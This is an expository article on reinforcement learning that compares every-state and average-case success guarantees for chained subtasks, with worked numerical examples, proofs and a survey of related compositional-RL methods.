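# Uniform versus average-case guarantees for subtasks over their entry states

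## Subtasks, entry sets and the theorem that joins them

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. For a long task, engineers often split the work into subtasks, train a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each one, and run the subtasks in a chain. If they know how likely each subtask is to succeed, they can multiply those probabilities to get a probability of success for the whole task.

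The theorem that justifies the multiplication guarantees that figure only if each subtask succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every state it can start in. This is called an every-state, or uniform, guarantee. An average guarantee only requires the mean success probability over some distribution of start states to be 0.95. Training and testing usually measure this mean.

### States, policies and options

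The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position and heading, and the actions might be to turn left, turn right or move forward. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action, and not on how the agent (the program that acts) got there.

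A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, every future event has a definite probability. The event that matters here is reaching a target set of states within a given number of steps.

Planning a long task one elementary action at a time is laborious. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, therefore extended actions to include options, which are closed-loop policies for acting over a period of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. A closed-loop policy keeps reacting to the current state instead of following a fixed script. An option has a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. A planner can choose among options much as it would among single actions.

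### Two meanings of "succeeds with probability p"

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, turned the option into a component that engineers can specify, train and test separately. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extended the framework to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In both versions a subtask c has four parts:

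- an entry set I_c, the states from which the agent may start the subtask;
- an exit set F_c, the states that count as the subtask completed;
- a time limit T_c, in steps;
- a policy π_c.

The designer fixes the first three in advance, and training produces the policy. A run of the subtask succeeds when the agent first reaches a state in F_c, and fails if the agent doesn't reach one within T_c steps.

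The success function σ_c(s) is the probability that the policy reaches the exit set within the time limit when it starts in state s. If the reward is 1 on first arrival in the exit set and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward from s equals σ_c(s), so a learner that collects more reward completes the subtask more often. But if each practice run starts from a randomly drawn entry state, the learner is raising the mean of σ_c(s) over those draws, which can increase even if σ_c(s) stays low for some entry states.

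Take an invented example, a robot that has to cross a room from a doorway. Its entry set is a patch of floor in the doorway. From the centre of the patch, which makes up 95% of the area, the policy succeeds with probability 0.99. From the edge, the other 5%, it succeeds with probability 0.30, perhaps because the door frame catches the robot on its first turn. Someone who tests the policy from uniformly random points on the patch should expect a success rate of

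0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.9555.

So the subtask meets an average guarantee of 0.95 under uniform sampling. The best every-state guarantee that it meets is 0.30.

Neary and colleagues use the every-state reading. Their specification for a subtask is a number p_c, and the policy satisfies it if σ_c(s) ≥ p_c for every s in I_c. An equivalent condition is that the infimum of σ_c, its greatest lower bound over the entry set, is at least p_c. (With infinitely many entry states there may be no single worst one, only a value that the success probability approaches, which is why the definition uses an infimum and not a minimum.)

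An average guarantee must specify the start distribution, because a policy's mean depends on it. An every-state guarantee of p implies an average guarantee of p under every start distribution. The converse fails for any one distribution, as the doorway example shows. It holds only if the average guarantee covers every possible distribution, including those that put all their weight on a single state, which makes the two guarantees equivalent.

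The average-case reading can also be a deliberate modelling choice. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) also divide an environment into rooms and train policies for each room, but they make the start distribution part of the environment. Each room has an entrance function, which maps each direction of entry to a probability distribution over the room's states. In one of their examples, the agent always enters at the same cell, and the distribution describes where a moving obstacle is at that moment. The agent's first state in the next room follows the entrance distribution for that direction, whichever exit state it left by. The value of a policy at the start of a run is then a mean over the initial distribution. The framework of Neary and colleagues has no such distribution, and the next subtask begins wherever the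 last one ended.

### The labyrinth and its high-level model

Neary and colleagues use a labyrinth of rooms as their running example. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a goal in the bottom left corner. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it fails the whole task. The agent must succeed overall with probability at least 0.95. Crossing a single room is a natural subtask, and the labyrinth has twelve such subtasks, which form several routes to the goal.

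The labyrinth comes in two forms. One is a grid with 1,600 states, each a combination of position and heading, in which every action has a 10% chance of producing the effect of a different action. In the other, the agent pushes a ball under simulated physics, and a state consists of four numbers that give the ball's position and velocity in the plane. Each entry or exit set in this second form contains the states in which the ball is within 0.5 metres of a specified point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second, so a ball that reaches the exit point too fast has not completed the subtask.

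When a subtask succeeds, a meta-policy chooses the next one to run. Neary and colleagues build a second, much smaller MDP, called the high-level model, to find a good meta-policy and predict how well it will do.

1. Put two environment states in the same group if exactly the same subtasks may start from both, and if either both or neither lie in the target set. Each group becomes one high-level state.
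2. The group that makes up the target set becomes the goal. The states outside the target set from which no subtask may start become the failure state.
3. The actions of the model are the subtasks. In each high-level state, the available actions are the subtasks that may start there.
4. Starting subtask c leads with probability p_c to the high-level state that contains its exit set, and with probability 1 − p_c to the failure state.

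A subtask that runs out of time counts as a failure wherever the agent is standing, because execution stops there.

The fourth step only makes sense if the exit set of c lies inside a single high-level state. Neary and colleagues ensure this with a condition they call composability. For any two subtasks, the exit set of the first must either lie wholly inside the entry set of the second or share no state with it. They also assume that each exit set either equals the target set or does not overlap it.

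Suppose composability failed in the ball labyrinth because one subtask counted as complete at speeds up to 1 metre per second, while the next could start only at speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. Completing the first subtask would then only sometimes leave the ball in a state where the second could start. The model would need another probability for how often that happens, and this probability would depend on the details of the first policy. With composability, a subtask's success is enough to determine which subtasks may follow.

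This does not determine how likely the next subtask is to succeed. Two exit states can both be legal starting points for it and still give it very different chances of success. The high-level model omits that difference. In the ball version, the true success probability is a function over a four-dimensional region, and the model replaces it with a constant, p_c. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the true probability may vary with the entry state, but they accept the simplification because it keeps planning and verification tractable. A model that kept the variation would have to track where in its exit set each subtask ends, which would bring back much of the detail that the grouping removed.

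In exchange, the arithmetic is simple. One route through the labyrinth avoids the lava and uses five subtasks. If each has p_c = 0.99, the model predicts an overall success probability of 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, just above the requirement.

The calculation can also derive the requirements on the subtasks from the overall requirement. If five subtasks share a target of 0.95 equally, each needs the fifth root of 0.95, about 0.990. For the general case, Neary and colleagues set up an optimization problem that minimizes the sum of the p_c while requiring that some meta-policy still reaches the goal with probability at least 0.95. The unknowns are the p_c and the expected number of times that the meta-policy starts each subtask in each high-level state. The constraints balance departures from a state against arrivals in it, where the arrivals through a subtask equal its expected number of starts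 times p_c. The problem is bilinear because it multiplies one set of unknowns by the other. A subtask that lies on no useful route can get p_c = 0, which any policy satisfies, so that subtask needs no training.

### The theorem and its proof

What connects these predictions to the real labyrinth is Theorem 1 of Neary and colleagues. Take a composable collection of subtasks, an initial state s_I and a target set, build the high-level model from them, and let μ be any policy in that model. Write [s] for the high-level state that contains the environment state s. The theorem is:

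If σ_c(s) ≥ p_c for every subtask c and every entry state s in I_c, then

Pr(the agent reaches the target set from s_I, using μ and the subtask policies) ≥ Pr(the high-level model reaches its goal from [s_I], using μ).

The high-level model is sound, meaning that the success probability it predicts is never higher than the true one. This holds for every meta-policy, not only the best one. The true probability may be much higher than the prediction.

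Neary and colleagues prove the theorem by working forward along the possible paths through the model, but working backward from the goal takes fewer steps. Let v_n(s) be the true probability that the agent, choosing a subtask in state s, reaches the target set in at most n further subtasks. Let w_n(x) be the corresponding probability in the high-level model from high-level state x. The claim is that v_n(s) ≥ w_n([s]) for every state s and every n.

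For n = 0, no subtasks remain. Both probabilities are 1 if s is in the target set and 0 otherwise, so the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds for n, and consider n + 1. If s is in the target set, both sides are 1. If [s] is the failure state, the right-hand side is 0, so there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the meta-policy picks some subtask c that may start in s.

1. To succeed from here, the agent must finish c in time at some exit state s′, and then reach the target set from s′ in at most n further subtasks. Let q(s, s′) be the probability that c, started in s, finishes in time at s′. Because the process has no memory, the true probability of success through c is the sum of q(s, s′) × v_n(s′) over all the exit states s′.
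2. By composability, all these exit states belong to one high-level state. Call it next(c). By assumption, v_n(s′) ≥ w_n(next(c)) for each of them, and the right-hand side is the same number every time. So the sum in step 1 is at least w_n(next(c)) times the sum of q(s, s′).
3. The sum of q(s, s′) over all exit states is the probability that c succeeds from s, which is σ_c(s). The true probability of success through c is therefore at least σ_c(s) × w_n(next(c)).
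4. Since s is an entry state of c, σ_c(s) ≥ p_c. The true probability is therefore at least p_c × w_n(next(c)), and this is exactly the model's probability of success through c.
5. If the meta-policy chooses at random among several subtasks, average both sides over its choice. The weights are the same on both sides, because μ depends only on the high-level state. This gives v_{n+1}(s) ≥ w_{n+1}([s]).

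So the claim holds for every n. As n grows, both probabilities rise towards the probability of ever reaching the target set or the goal, and the inequality still holds in the limit. Setting s = s_I gives the theorem.

Only step 4 of the proof uses the condition "for every entry state". In that step, s is the state in which the previous subtask left the agent. The proof doesn't determine which entry state that will be, so the bound must hold at all of them.

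The forward proof depends on the same point. Neary and colleagues extend a path by one subtask and write the new subtask's probability of success as a weighted mean over the states in which it might begin. They specify the weights α(s) only as "some distribution" over those states, which is enough because if every value in a weighted mean is at least p_c, the mean is at least p_c whatever the weights. In a running system, the weights are the induced entry distribution, which describes where the earlier subtasks leave the agent, given that all of them succeeded. It therefore depends on the earlier policies and on the randomness of the environment.

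The every-state condition also lets the proof multiply p_c by p_c without assuming that subtasks are independent, because each bound holds no matter what happened earlier. Multiplying probabilities normally requires independence, but subtasks in a chain are not independent, since the way one succeeds affects the chances of the next. For example, a robot that tends to finish the first room hard against the wall may start the second room from its worst position.

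The argument also holds when the agent sees only part of the state. A policy may then need to use its history of observations and actions, but Neary and colleagues restart that history with each subtask, so the probability of success still depends only on the state in which the subtask begins. They must also assume that some mechanism stops a subtask once it reaches an exit state.

The argument so far takes the numbers p_c as given, but in practice someone has to supply them. Neary and colleagues say one should check the infimum of σ_c over the entry set, but add that it cannot be known exactly. In their experiments they used the success rate over runs from randomly drawn entry states, which estimates a mean. For the doorway, the same procedure would give a p_c of about 0.96, but step 4 allows at most 0.30. This raises the question of what the theorem still guarantees when p_c is an average.

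## Why an average over entry states does not support the theorem

When p_c is an average, the theorem's condition can be false, as it is for the doorway with p_c = 0.9555, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The model's prediction could still be right, so it is worth working out how wrong it can be.

Suppose another subtask brings the robot to the doorway. Let q be the probability that it leaves the robot at the edge, given that it succeeded. The robot then crosses the room with probability

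0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q = 0.99 − 0.69q.

The high-level model uses a success probability of 0.9555 for the crossing, whatever q is. This value is exactly right at q = 0.05, because the robot then arrives at the edge as often as uniform sampling would place it there. At q = 0.5 the true probability is 0.645, and at q = 1 it is 0.30. If the crossing has to succeed with probability at least 0.95, q can't go above about 0.058.

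The specification of the earlier subtask puts no limit on q. Composability only requires that subtask's exit set to lie inside the doorway patch, so stopping against the frame counts as success just as much as stopping in the middle. Training the earlier subtask to a higher success rate doesn't necessarily help, because it could reach the doorway every time and still always stop at the edge.

Arrivals near the edge may even be typical. A subtask ends as soon as the agent reaches an exit state, and an object that moves in small steps first reaches a region at its boundary. In the ball labyrinth of Neary and colleagues, the exit limits are 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. Suppose that in one time step the ball moves less than 0.05 metres and its velocity changes by less than 0.05 metres per second. The ball was outside the exit set one step before arrival, so on arrival its distance or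 its speed must be within 10% of the limit. Uniform sampling over the same set would put only about 34% of starts there (1 − 0.9⁴). The next policy may or may not do worse from those states, but most uniform test runs would start from states unlike those where the chain starts it.

Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021) encountered the doorway problem in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, where a simulated robot navigates mazes of nine and sixteen rooms with a small square region in each doorway. They trained an option for each step between neighbouring regions, estimated its average transition probabilities over some distribution of states in the starting region, and planned with those averages. They point out that the robot is more likely to hit a wall from near the boundary of a region than from its interior. The direction the robot faces also matters, because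 a robot that cannot reverse has more trouble leaving a doorway if it arrives facing the wrong way.

Their full algorithm re-estimates the averages over the states that the current plan produces, retrains the options on those states, and plans again. When they instead planned only once, with a fixed distribution, the system performed poorly. The robot often got stuck at walls on the boundary of the regions, in states that the fixed distribution very rarely sampled. They call this mismatch between the sampled states and the states the robot reached only the likely cause. Planning once also removed the retraining, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bad estimates from the effect of policies with too little practice at the boundary.

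### Longer chains

If several such rooms are in a row and each subtask starts at the edge with probability q, whatever happened before, the model predicts 0.9555ⁿ for n subtasks, while the true probability is (0.99 − 0.69q)ⁿ.

| Subtasks | Predicted | True, q = 0.2 | True, q = 0.5 | True, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.852 | 0.645 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.913 | 0.726 | 0.416 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.796 | 0.449 | 0.112 | 0.002 |
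| 10 | 0.634 | 0.202 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |

At q = 0.2, the prediction is too high by a factor of 1.12 for one subtask, 1.77 for five and 3.15 for ten. The factor grows exponentially because each subtask multiplies it by about 1.12. The difference between the predicted and actual probabilities grows more slowly, from 0.10 for one subtask to 0.43 for ten. It shrinks again in very long chains, where both probabilities approach zero.

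Small errors matter most when the requirement is strict. On the labyrinth's five-subtask route, a success probability of 0.99 per subtask barely meets the requirement. If the true probability were 0.98 for each, the chain would succeed with probability 0.904 and fail about twice as often as the model predicts.

In a real chain, q may also change from one subtask to the next. *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023) presents a method motivated by this problem. It reports that even if training matches the end states of one skill to the start states of the next, the end states gradually drift away and later skills fail. Suppose q rises in equal steps from 0.05 at the first doorway to 0.65 at the fifth. The chain then succeeds with probability 0.213, against the predicted 0.796. Checking only the first subtask in use would not reveal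 this, because that subtask succeeds exactly as often as predicted.

Even a system designed to avoid the problem may not avoid it completely. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) taught a simulated robot arm to reach for, grasp and lift a cube, training each later skill from states in which the previous skill had ended. Tested separately, the three skills had mean success rates of 0.978, 0.940 and 0.987. In the chain, the rates were 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, each counted over the runs that got that far. Each rate fell by less than 0.03, but the chain's overall success rate was 0.858 over 450 runs, compared with about 0.907 for the product of the separate rates. Part of this difference may be chance, since the 95% intervals on the separate rates for reaching and grasping were about ±0.03.

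*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) derives a general bound on the damage for models that learn single reasoning steps and then have to chain them. The error summed over the chain is at most the average single-step error times a coverage factor. This factor is the largest ratio, across situations, of how often the chain visits a situation, summed over its steps, to how often training samples it. For a single doorway with q = 1, the ratio at the edge is 1/0.05 = 20. The average failure probability is 0.0445, so the bound on failure is 0.89, while the true value is 0.70. Five such doorways raise the factor to 100 and the bound to 4.45, which is useless for a probability because it exceeds 1. The bound is also tight in the worst case, so a better proof could not remove the factor without further assumptions.

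### What an average does establish

An average still limits how common bad entry states can be. Let ε be the mean probability of failure over the start distribution. Let m be the share of that distribution that falls on states where the policy fails with probability t or more. Those states alone contribute at least m × t to the mean, and the other states cannot contribute less than zero. So ε ≥ m × t, and therefore

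m ≤ ε/t.

This is Markov's inequality. For the doorway, ε = 0.0445, so the states from which the policy fails at least half the time make up at most 8.9% of the patch (the true figure is 5%). The bound is much weaker for moderate failure probabilities. With t = 0.1, it allows up to 44.5% of the patch to fall short of a required success probability of 0.90. Ensuring that at most 1% of the patch has a failure probability above 0.1 would require an average success probability of at least 0.999.

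The theorem needs every entry state to be good, but the bound only limits the total weight of the bad ones. If the entry set is finite, a high enough average can still rule out bad states. With N equally weighted entry states, each has weight 1/N, so if ε/t is below 1/N, no state can fail with probability t or more. For ten states and t = 0.1, the mean failure probability would have to be below 0.01. This could work for the small entry sets in the grid labyrinth, if the average were known exactly.

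In a continuous entry set, such as the ball's positions and velocities, no average is high enough to support the theorem. Under uniform sampling, a single point has probability zero, and so does a line across the doorway patch or the patch's whole boundary. The policy could fail with certainty at all those states without changing the mean, so an average of 1 is compatible with an infimum of 0. An assumption about how quickly σ(s) can change between neighbouring states would rule out isolated bad points, but that would be extra information about the policy.

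A robot placed at random will never land exactly on one bad point, but a robot that always arrives in the same way can land on it every time. If the simulator has no randomness, the initial state is fixed and the policies are deterministic, each subtask starts from exactly the same state in every run. σ(s) can then only be 0 or 1, because a run from a given state always goes the same way. An average of 0.9555 therefore means that the policy always fails from 4.45% of the entry set, and the next subtask succeeds in every run or in none, depending on whether its one entry state is in that 4.45%.

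### Training towards the average

A learner that maximizes average success can lower the probability of success from the worst entry state. We can compare the doorway policy with a second policy that succeeds with probability 0.94 from every point on the patch.

The second policy averages 0.94, so an average objective ranks it below the first, which averages 0.9555. But only the second policy meets a requirement of 0.90 from every entry state. It also succeeds more often in use whenever q is above about 0.072, because the first policy's success rate, 0.99 − 0.69q, is then below 0.94. Over five doorways, the second policy succeeds with probability 0.734 wherever the robot arrives, while the first policy's probability ranges from 0.002 to 0.951 depending on the entry states.

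The first policy has the higher average because the centre counts for 95% of the average and the edge for 5%, so one percentage point at the centre is worth as much as nineteen at the edge. When a learner moves from the second policy to the first, its average gains 0.0475 from the centre and loses 0.032 from the edge. The average rises by 0.0155, but the worst case drops from 0.94 to 0.30.

Still, this trade-off isn't inevitable. A policy that could tell where it had started could act like the first policy from the centre and like the second from the edge. It would succeed with probability 0.99 from the centre and 0.94 from the edge, and its average of 0.9875 would be higher than that of either policy. More generally, if the agent sees the full state and knows how much time it has left, some single policy is at least as good as every other from every entry state. With unlimited training and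 a flexible enough policy, maximizing the average would therefore also maximize σ(s) almost everywhere that the start distribution covers.

The conflict appears when the learner falls short of that ideal. Its neural network may be too small to treat the edge differently, or training may stop before the agent has practised enough there. The agent may also be unable to see the difference. In one version of the labyrinth, for example, Neary and colleagues give it only an image of its immediate surroundings.

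Testing on the training distribution will not expose the trade-off. Neary and colleagues draw start states uniformly from the entry set, both during training and for each subtask's 300 test runs. In the doorway, only about 15 of those test runs would start at the edge.

More training from the same start states may not help either. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) reports on robot skills that did well from curated start states, close to where successful demonstrations began. For example, picking up an object worked in 28 of 29 runs. The same policies stalled when the skills were run in sequence, with each skill starting from the gripper position, object positions and camera view that the previous one had left. The two tests used different criteria for success, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The paper's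 hypothesis is that more data of the same kind would mostly train the skills where they are already competent, and that they need data from the states that occur in a chain.

### The planner's choice of route

So far q has been a fixed property of the chain. But the planner chooses the chain, so it also chooses q.

Suppose two corridors lead to the doorway. The subtask for the first corridor succeeds with probability 0.97 and leaves the robot at the edge 5% of the time. The subtask for the second succeeds with probability 0.98 and leaves it there 80% of the time. The high-level model has the same figure for crossing the room after either corridor, so it predicts

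- 0.97 × 0.9555 = 0.927 for the first route;
- 0.98 × 0.9555 = 0.936 for the second.

The planner takes the second route because the model predicts that its probability of success is one percentage point higher. Its true probability is 0.98 × 0.438 = 0.429, less than half the first route's 0.927. If every p_c were a true lower bound, the planner might still miss the best route, but the route it took would do at least as well as predicted.

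The planner also tends to select subtasks whose ratings are too high, because it looks for the highest product of ratings. If the two doorway policies are offered as separate subtasks, it takes the one rated 0.9555 over the one rated 0.94, even where the first is worse in use. When some subtasks are rated above their true success probabilities in use and others below, the planner uses the overrated subtasks more often than their true quality justifies. Errors that cancel out across the whole collection of subtasks therefore need not cancel along the chosen route.

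Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. In its simplest form, the errors are random noise. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the resulting bias from Jensen's inequality. For success rates, this means the expected value of the highest of several estimates is at least as high as the highest of their expected values. If ten subtasks all have a true success rate of 0.95 and someone estimates each rate from 300 runs, the highest estimate will be about 0.02 too high on average.

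More test runs shrink that noise but don't correct an error in the start distribution, because the estimate for the doorway then converges to 0.9555. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this second kind of error can be large even if the model is accurate on held-out data and the policy is chosen and evaluated on separate samples. A bias that is small on the historical data can become large on the cases that the new policy singles out. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment rule could beat a random one, and the standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Their problem involves one-off decisions rather than chains of subtasks, but the mechanism carries over, because a choice based on a model changes the distribution on which the model was accurate.

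Overestimates of success can affect the training procedure of Neary and colleagues in several ways. After each round of training, the procedure computes the meta-policy with the highest predicted success and stops as soon as that prediction exceeds the requirement, so estimates that are too high by chance can end training early. To decide what to train next, it can pick the subtask that falls furthest short of its target. A subtask whose success is overestimated seems to have met its target already, so it gets no further training, while an underestimated one gets more.

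The procedure also changes routes. In the grid labyrinth it first trained the subtasks for a short path through the lava rooms. One of them levelled off at an estimated 0.88, and the planner switched to the five-subtask route around the lava. Neary and colleagues later reused trained subtasks, along with their old estimates, in new labyrinths made from the same rooms. They verified the requirement of 0.95 for the last of these labyrinths without the agent taking a step in it. This reuse is valid when the guarantees hold for every entry state, and it is one of the main attractions of the framework. An average carries over only if the states in which the agent enters each room in the new labyrinth are no harder, on average, than the random starts of the original test.

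### Errors in the other direction

An average can also be too low. If the earlier subtask always leaves the robot in the centre of the doorway, then q = 0 and the crossing succeeds with probability 0.99. Five such subtasks all succeed with probability 0.951, whereas the model predicts 0.796.

The same thing can happen without a careful predecessor, because runs with bad starts tend to fail and drop out. Suppose the robot begins at a uniformly random point and, after each successful crossing, enters the next doorway in the same region as before, edge or centre. The first crossing succeeds with probability 0.9555, as predicted. But most of the runs that began at the edge have failed, so they make up only 0.05 × 0.30 / 0.9555, or about 1.6%, of the survivors. Over five doorways the probability of success is 0.95 × 0.99⁵ + 0.05 × 0.30⁵, or about 0.904, well above 0.796.

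*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on long sequences of dependent calls to software services, found a large error in this direction. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed single steps in isolation 94.9% of the time on average. If steps failed independently at that rate, it would complete about 35% of twenty-step chains, but it completed 72.7%. Easier starting points could explain the difference, but so could the grading. The benchmark grades a chain on its final step and on the earlier checks that later steps depend on, so an agent can pass a chain without passing every step it would have to pass in isolation.

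## When an average over entry states is enough

An average over entry states is the number the planner needs when the start distribution used to compute it matches the distribution of states in which the subtask begins in use, even if the policy does badly from some of those states. If the two distributions differ, the average misleads the planner.

### The product rule

Take a fixed chain of subtasks c_1, …, c_n, and let η_1 be the distribution of the chain's initial state. For each later subtask c_i, let η_i be its induced entry distribution, given that c_1 to c_{i−1} all succeeded. Write P_i for the mean of σ_i(s) when s follows η_i. Then

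Pr(all n subtasks succeed) = P_1 × P_2 × … × P_n.

The proof has two steps.

1. The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This holds for any events, independent or not.
2. The factor for c_i is therefore its probability of success given that all the earlier subtasks succeeded. From an entry state s, that probability is σ_i(s) whatever happened before, because the process has no memory. Averaging over the entry states of the surviving runs gives P_i.

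The robot in the earlier example begins at a uniformly random point of the first doorway and enters each later doorway in the same region, edge or centre. As runs that began at the edge fail, the average success probability rises from 0.956 at the first doorway to 0.979, 0.987, 0.989 and 0.990 at the next four. The product of these five averages is 0.904, the true probability of passing all five doorways.

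The averages must account for all the earlier successes, not only the latest one. Suppose that successful crossings starting at the edge of a doorway always end at the edge of the next, while 20% of those starting in the centre do. A tester who starts one crossing from uniformly random points will find that about 21% of successful arrivals are at the edge, and will expect the next crossing to succeed with probability 0.843. That is correct for the second doorway, but at the third, 26% of the surviving runs arrive at the edge and the crossing succeeds with probability 0.810. The rate falls further after that.

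A tester can estimate each P_i by running the chain many times and dividing the number of runs that finish c_i by the number that start it. The product of these fractions is the share of runs that finish the whole chain, so for a single chain the tester learns nothing from the rule that the full test runs don't already show. For the cube-lifting arm of Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, for example, the three success rates in the chain multiply to 0.859, which matches the measured 0.858 apart from rounding. The rule is more useful when a simulator can store the states in which one subtask ended and start the next one from them, because the tester can then train and test a late subtask without rerunning everything before it.

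In the high-level model of Neary and colleagues, a successful subtask always leads to the same high-level state. A deterministic meta-policy therefore runs one fixed chain of subtasks, and the product rule gives its exact probability of success. But each chain has its own entry distributions, so the same subtask can have a different average in each, whereas the every-state theorem uses one number per subtask for all chains.

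### Learning the subtasks in order

To use the product rule, a learner needs to know each subtask's entry distribution before training it, and this distribution depends on the policies for the earlier subtasks. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues' DiRL algorithm (*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, 2021) therefore trains the subtasks outwards from the beginning of the route.

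The user writes the task in a formal language, for example "go to the top-left or the bottom-right room, then to the top-right room, and avoid the obstacle throughout". A program turns this into a graph without cycles. Each vertex represents a region of the state space, and each edge represents the subtask of moving safely from one region to another. If the policy for an edge succeeds with average probability P, the edge has weight −log P. Adding these weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total weight is the one most likely to succeed. With natural logarithms, a subtask with P = 0.97 has weight 0.030 and one with P = 0.30 has weight 1.204.

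Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, settles the vertices of a graph in order of their distance from the start. DiRL follows the same order and trains policies along the way:

1. Among the regions not yet settled, pick the one with the cheapest known route from the start.
2. Run the trained policies along that route from random initial states, and collect the states in which successful runs reach the region.
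3. For each edge that leaves the region, train a policy from these start states and estimate its success probability from simulated runs.
4. Repeat until the chosen region is a final one, then return the policies along its route.

Step 2 collects states only from runs that completed the whole route so far, so these states follow the induced entry distribution. The final plan reaches each region by the same route, so each policy starts from the same distribution of states it was trained on.

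By Theorem 4.2 of Jothimurugan and colleagues, the returned plan satisfies the specification with probability at least exp(−c), where c is the total cost of its route. exp(−c) equals the product of the averages P_i, which is the exact probability that the agent completes each edge in turn, at the first opportunity. The theorem gives only a lower bound because a run can also satisfy the specification in other ways, such as by passing through the regions of another permitted route.

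The theorem is about the true averages, but the program has only estimates from simulated runs. DiRL also assumes the simulator can restart from any state it has already visited. Without that ability, the learner can run the earlier policies from the initial state each time and continue from wherever they end, which takes more simulation.

The prediction for the chosen route is right, but the route may not be the best one. In DiRL, unlike in Dijkstra's algorithm, the cost of leaving a vertex depends on the path taken to reach it. Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore describe the order of training as a heuristic.

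In the earlier example of two corridors to the doorway, the second is slightly more reliable but usually leaves the robot at the edge. DiRL settles the doorway through that corridor, because it is the cheaper way to get there, and trains the crossing only from those arrivals. If training produced the doorway policy, DiRL would correctly predict 0.429 for the whole route, but it would never find out that the first corridor offers 0.927. (Training from so many edge starts might well produce a better policy for the edge.)

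Jothimurugan and colleagues tested DiRL on a simulated robot in buildings of nine and sixteen rooms and on a simulated arm that picks up and places a block. In the sixteen-room building with all doors open, DiRL learned good policies for all five increasingly long specifications, while none of the five rival methods succeeded beyond the second. The number of simulated steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. It trains each policy at most once, whereas abstract value iteration, one of the rival methods, retrains every policy several times. These tests compared complete algorithms, so they don't separate the effect of the start states from the effects of planning and splitting up the task.

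### Changes that void the averages

The product rule holds for one chain with particular policies and a particular initial distribution. Several ordinary changes make the old averages invalid:

- **A new route.** If the robot comes through the second corridor instead of the first, the same policy crosses the room with probability 0.438 instead of 0.9555.
- **A retrained earlier policy.** Suppose more training raises the first corridor's success rate from 0.97 to 0.99, but the robot now ends at the edge half the time. The probability for the corridor and the crossing together falls from 0.927 to 0.99 × 0.645, or about 0.639.
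- **A different initial state.** The five crossings that succeed with probability 0.904 from a random start succeed with probability 0.951 from the centre and 0.002 from the edge, since the robot stays in the same region throughout.
- **Reuse in another task.** In a new task, other subtasks come first and leave the agent in other states.

If designers change subtask c_k, they must remeasure the averages for c_k and every later subtask, but the averages for earlier subtasks remain valid. With every-state guarantees, they would only need to recheck c_k. DiRL's averages therefore suit a system trained once for one task, but are a poor fit for a library of subtasks to combine freely, which is what Neary and colleagues' framework is for.

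### When the distribution changes only a little

A change of route or policy may alter the entry distribution only slightly, and it's then possible to keep part of the old guarantee. Let μ be the start distribution used in testing and ν the entry distribution in use. Suppose no set of entry states is more than C times as likely under ν as under μ. This number C is a bound on the density ratio. Then

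failure probability in use ≤ C × failure probability in testing.

For a finite entry set, the failure probability in use is the sum of ν(s) × (1 − σ(s)) over the entry states. Each ν(s) is at most C × μ(s), and 1 − σ(s) is never negative. The failure probability in use is therefore at most C times the failure probability in testing, which is the sum of μ(s) × (1 − σ(s)). For a continuous entry set, integrals replace the sums.

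If the robot arrives at the edge 20% of the time instead of 5%, then C = 4. The bound on the failure probability is 4 × 0.0445 = 0.178, and the true value is 0.148. To ensure a success probability of at least 0.95 in use with C = 4, the average success probability in testing would have to be at least 0.9875.

This bound is useful for entry distributions that nobody has seen yet. A tester who can sample from ν can instead measure the failure probability under ν directly. If the same C holds for every route the planner might choose, and ε is the tested failure probability, then 1 − Cε can serve as p_c in the high-level model. By the product rule, the model's prediction is then a lower bound for every meta-policy, as it is under every-state guarantees.

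Composability alone doesn't guarantee such a C, since it allows a subtask to stop at the edge every time. The designer would have to add a limit to each subtask's specification. For example, requiring that successful runs end at the edge at most 10% of the time gives C = 2 for the doorway. The subtask would also have to meet this limit for every entry distribution that its predecessors are allowed to produce.

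### Where the ratio comes from

Bounds of this kind go back at least to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Their algorithm improves a policy using a restart distribution, which lets the learner begin practice in states other than the task's usual initial ones. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) credits Kakade and Langford with first noting the lemmas that extend a result from such a distribution to performance on the whole task.

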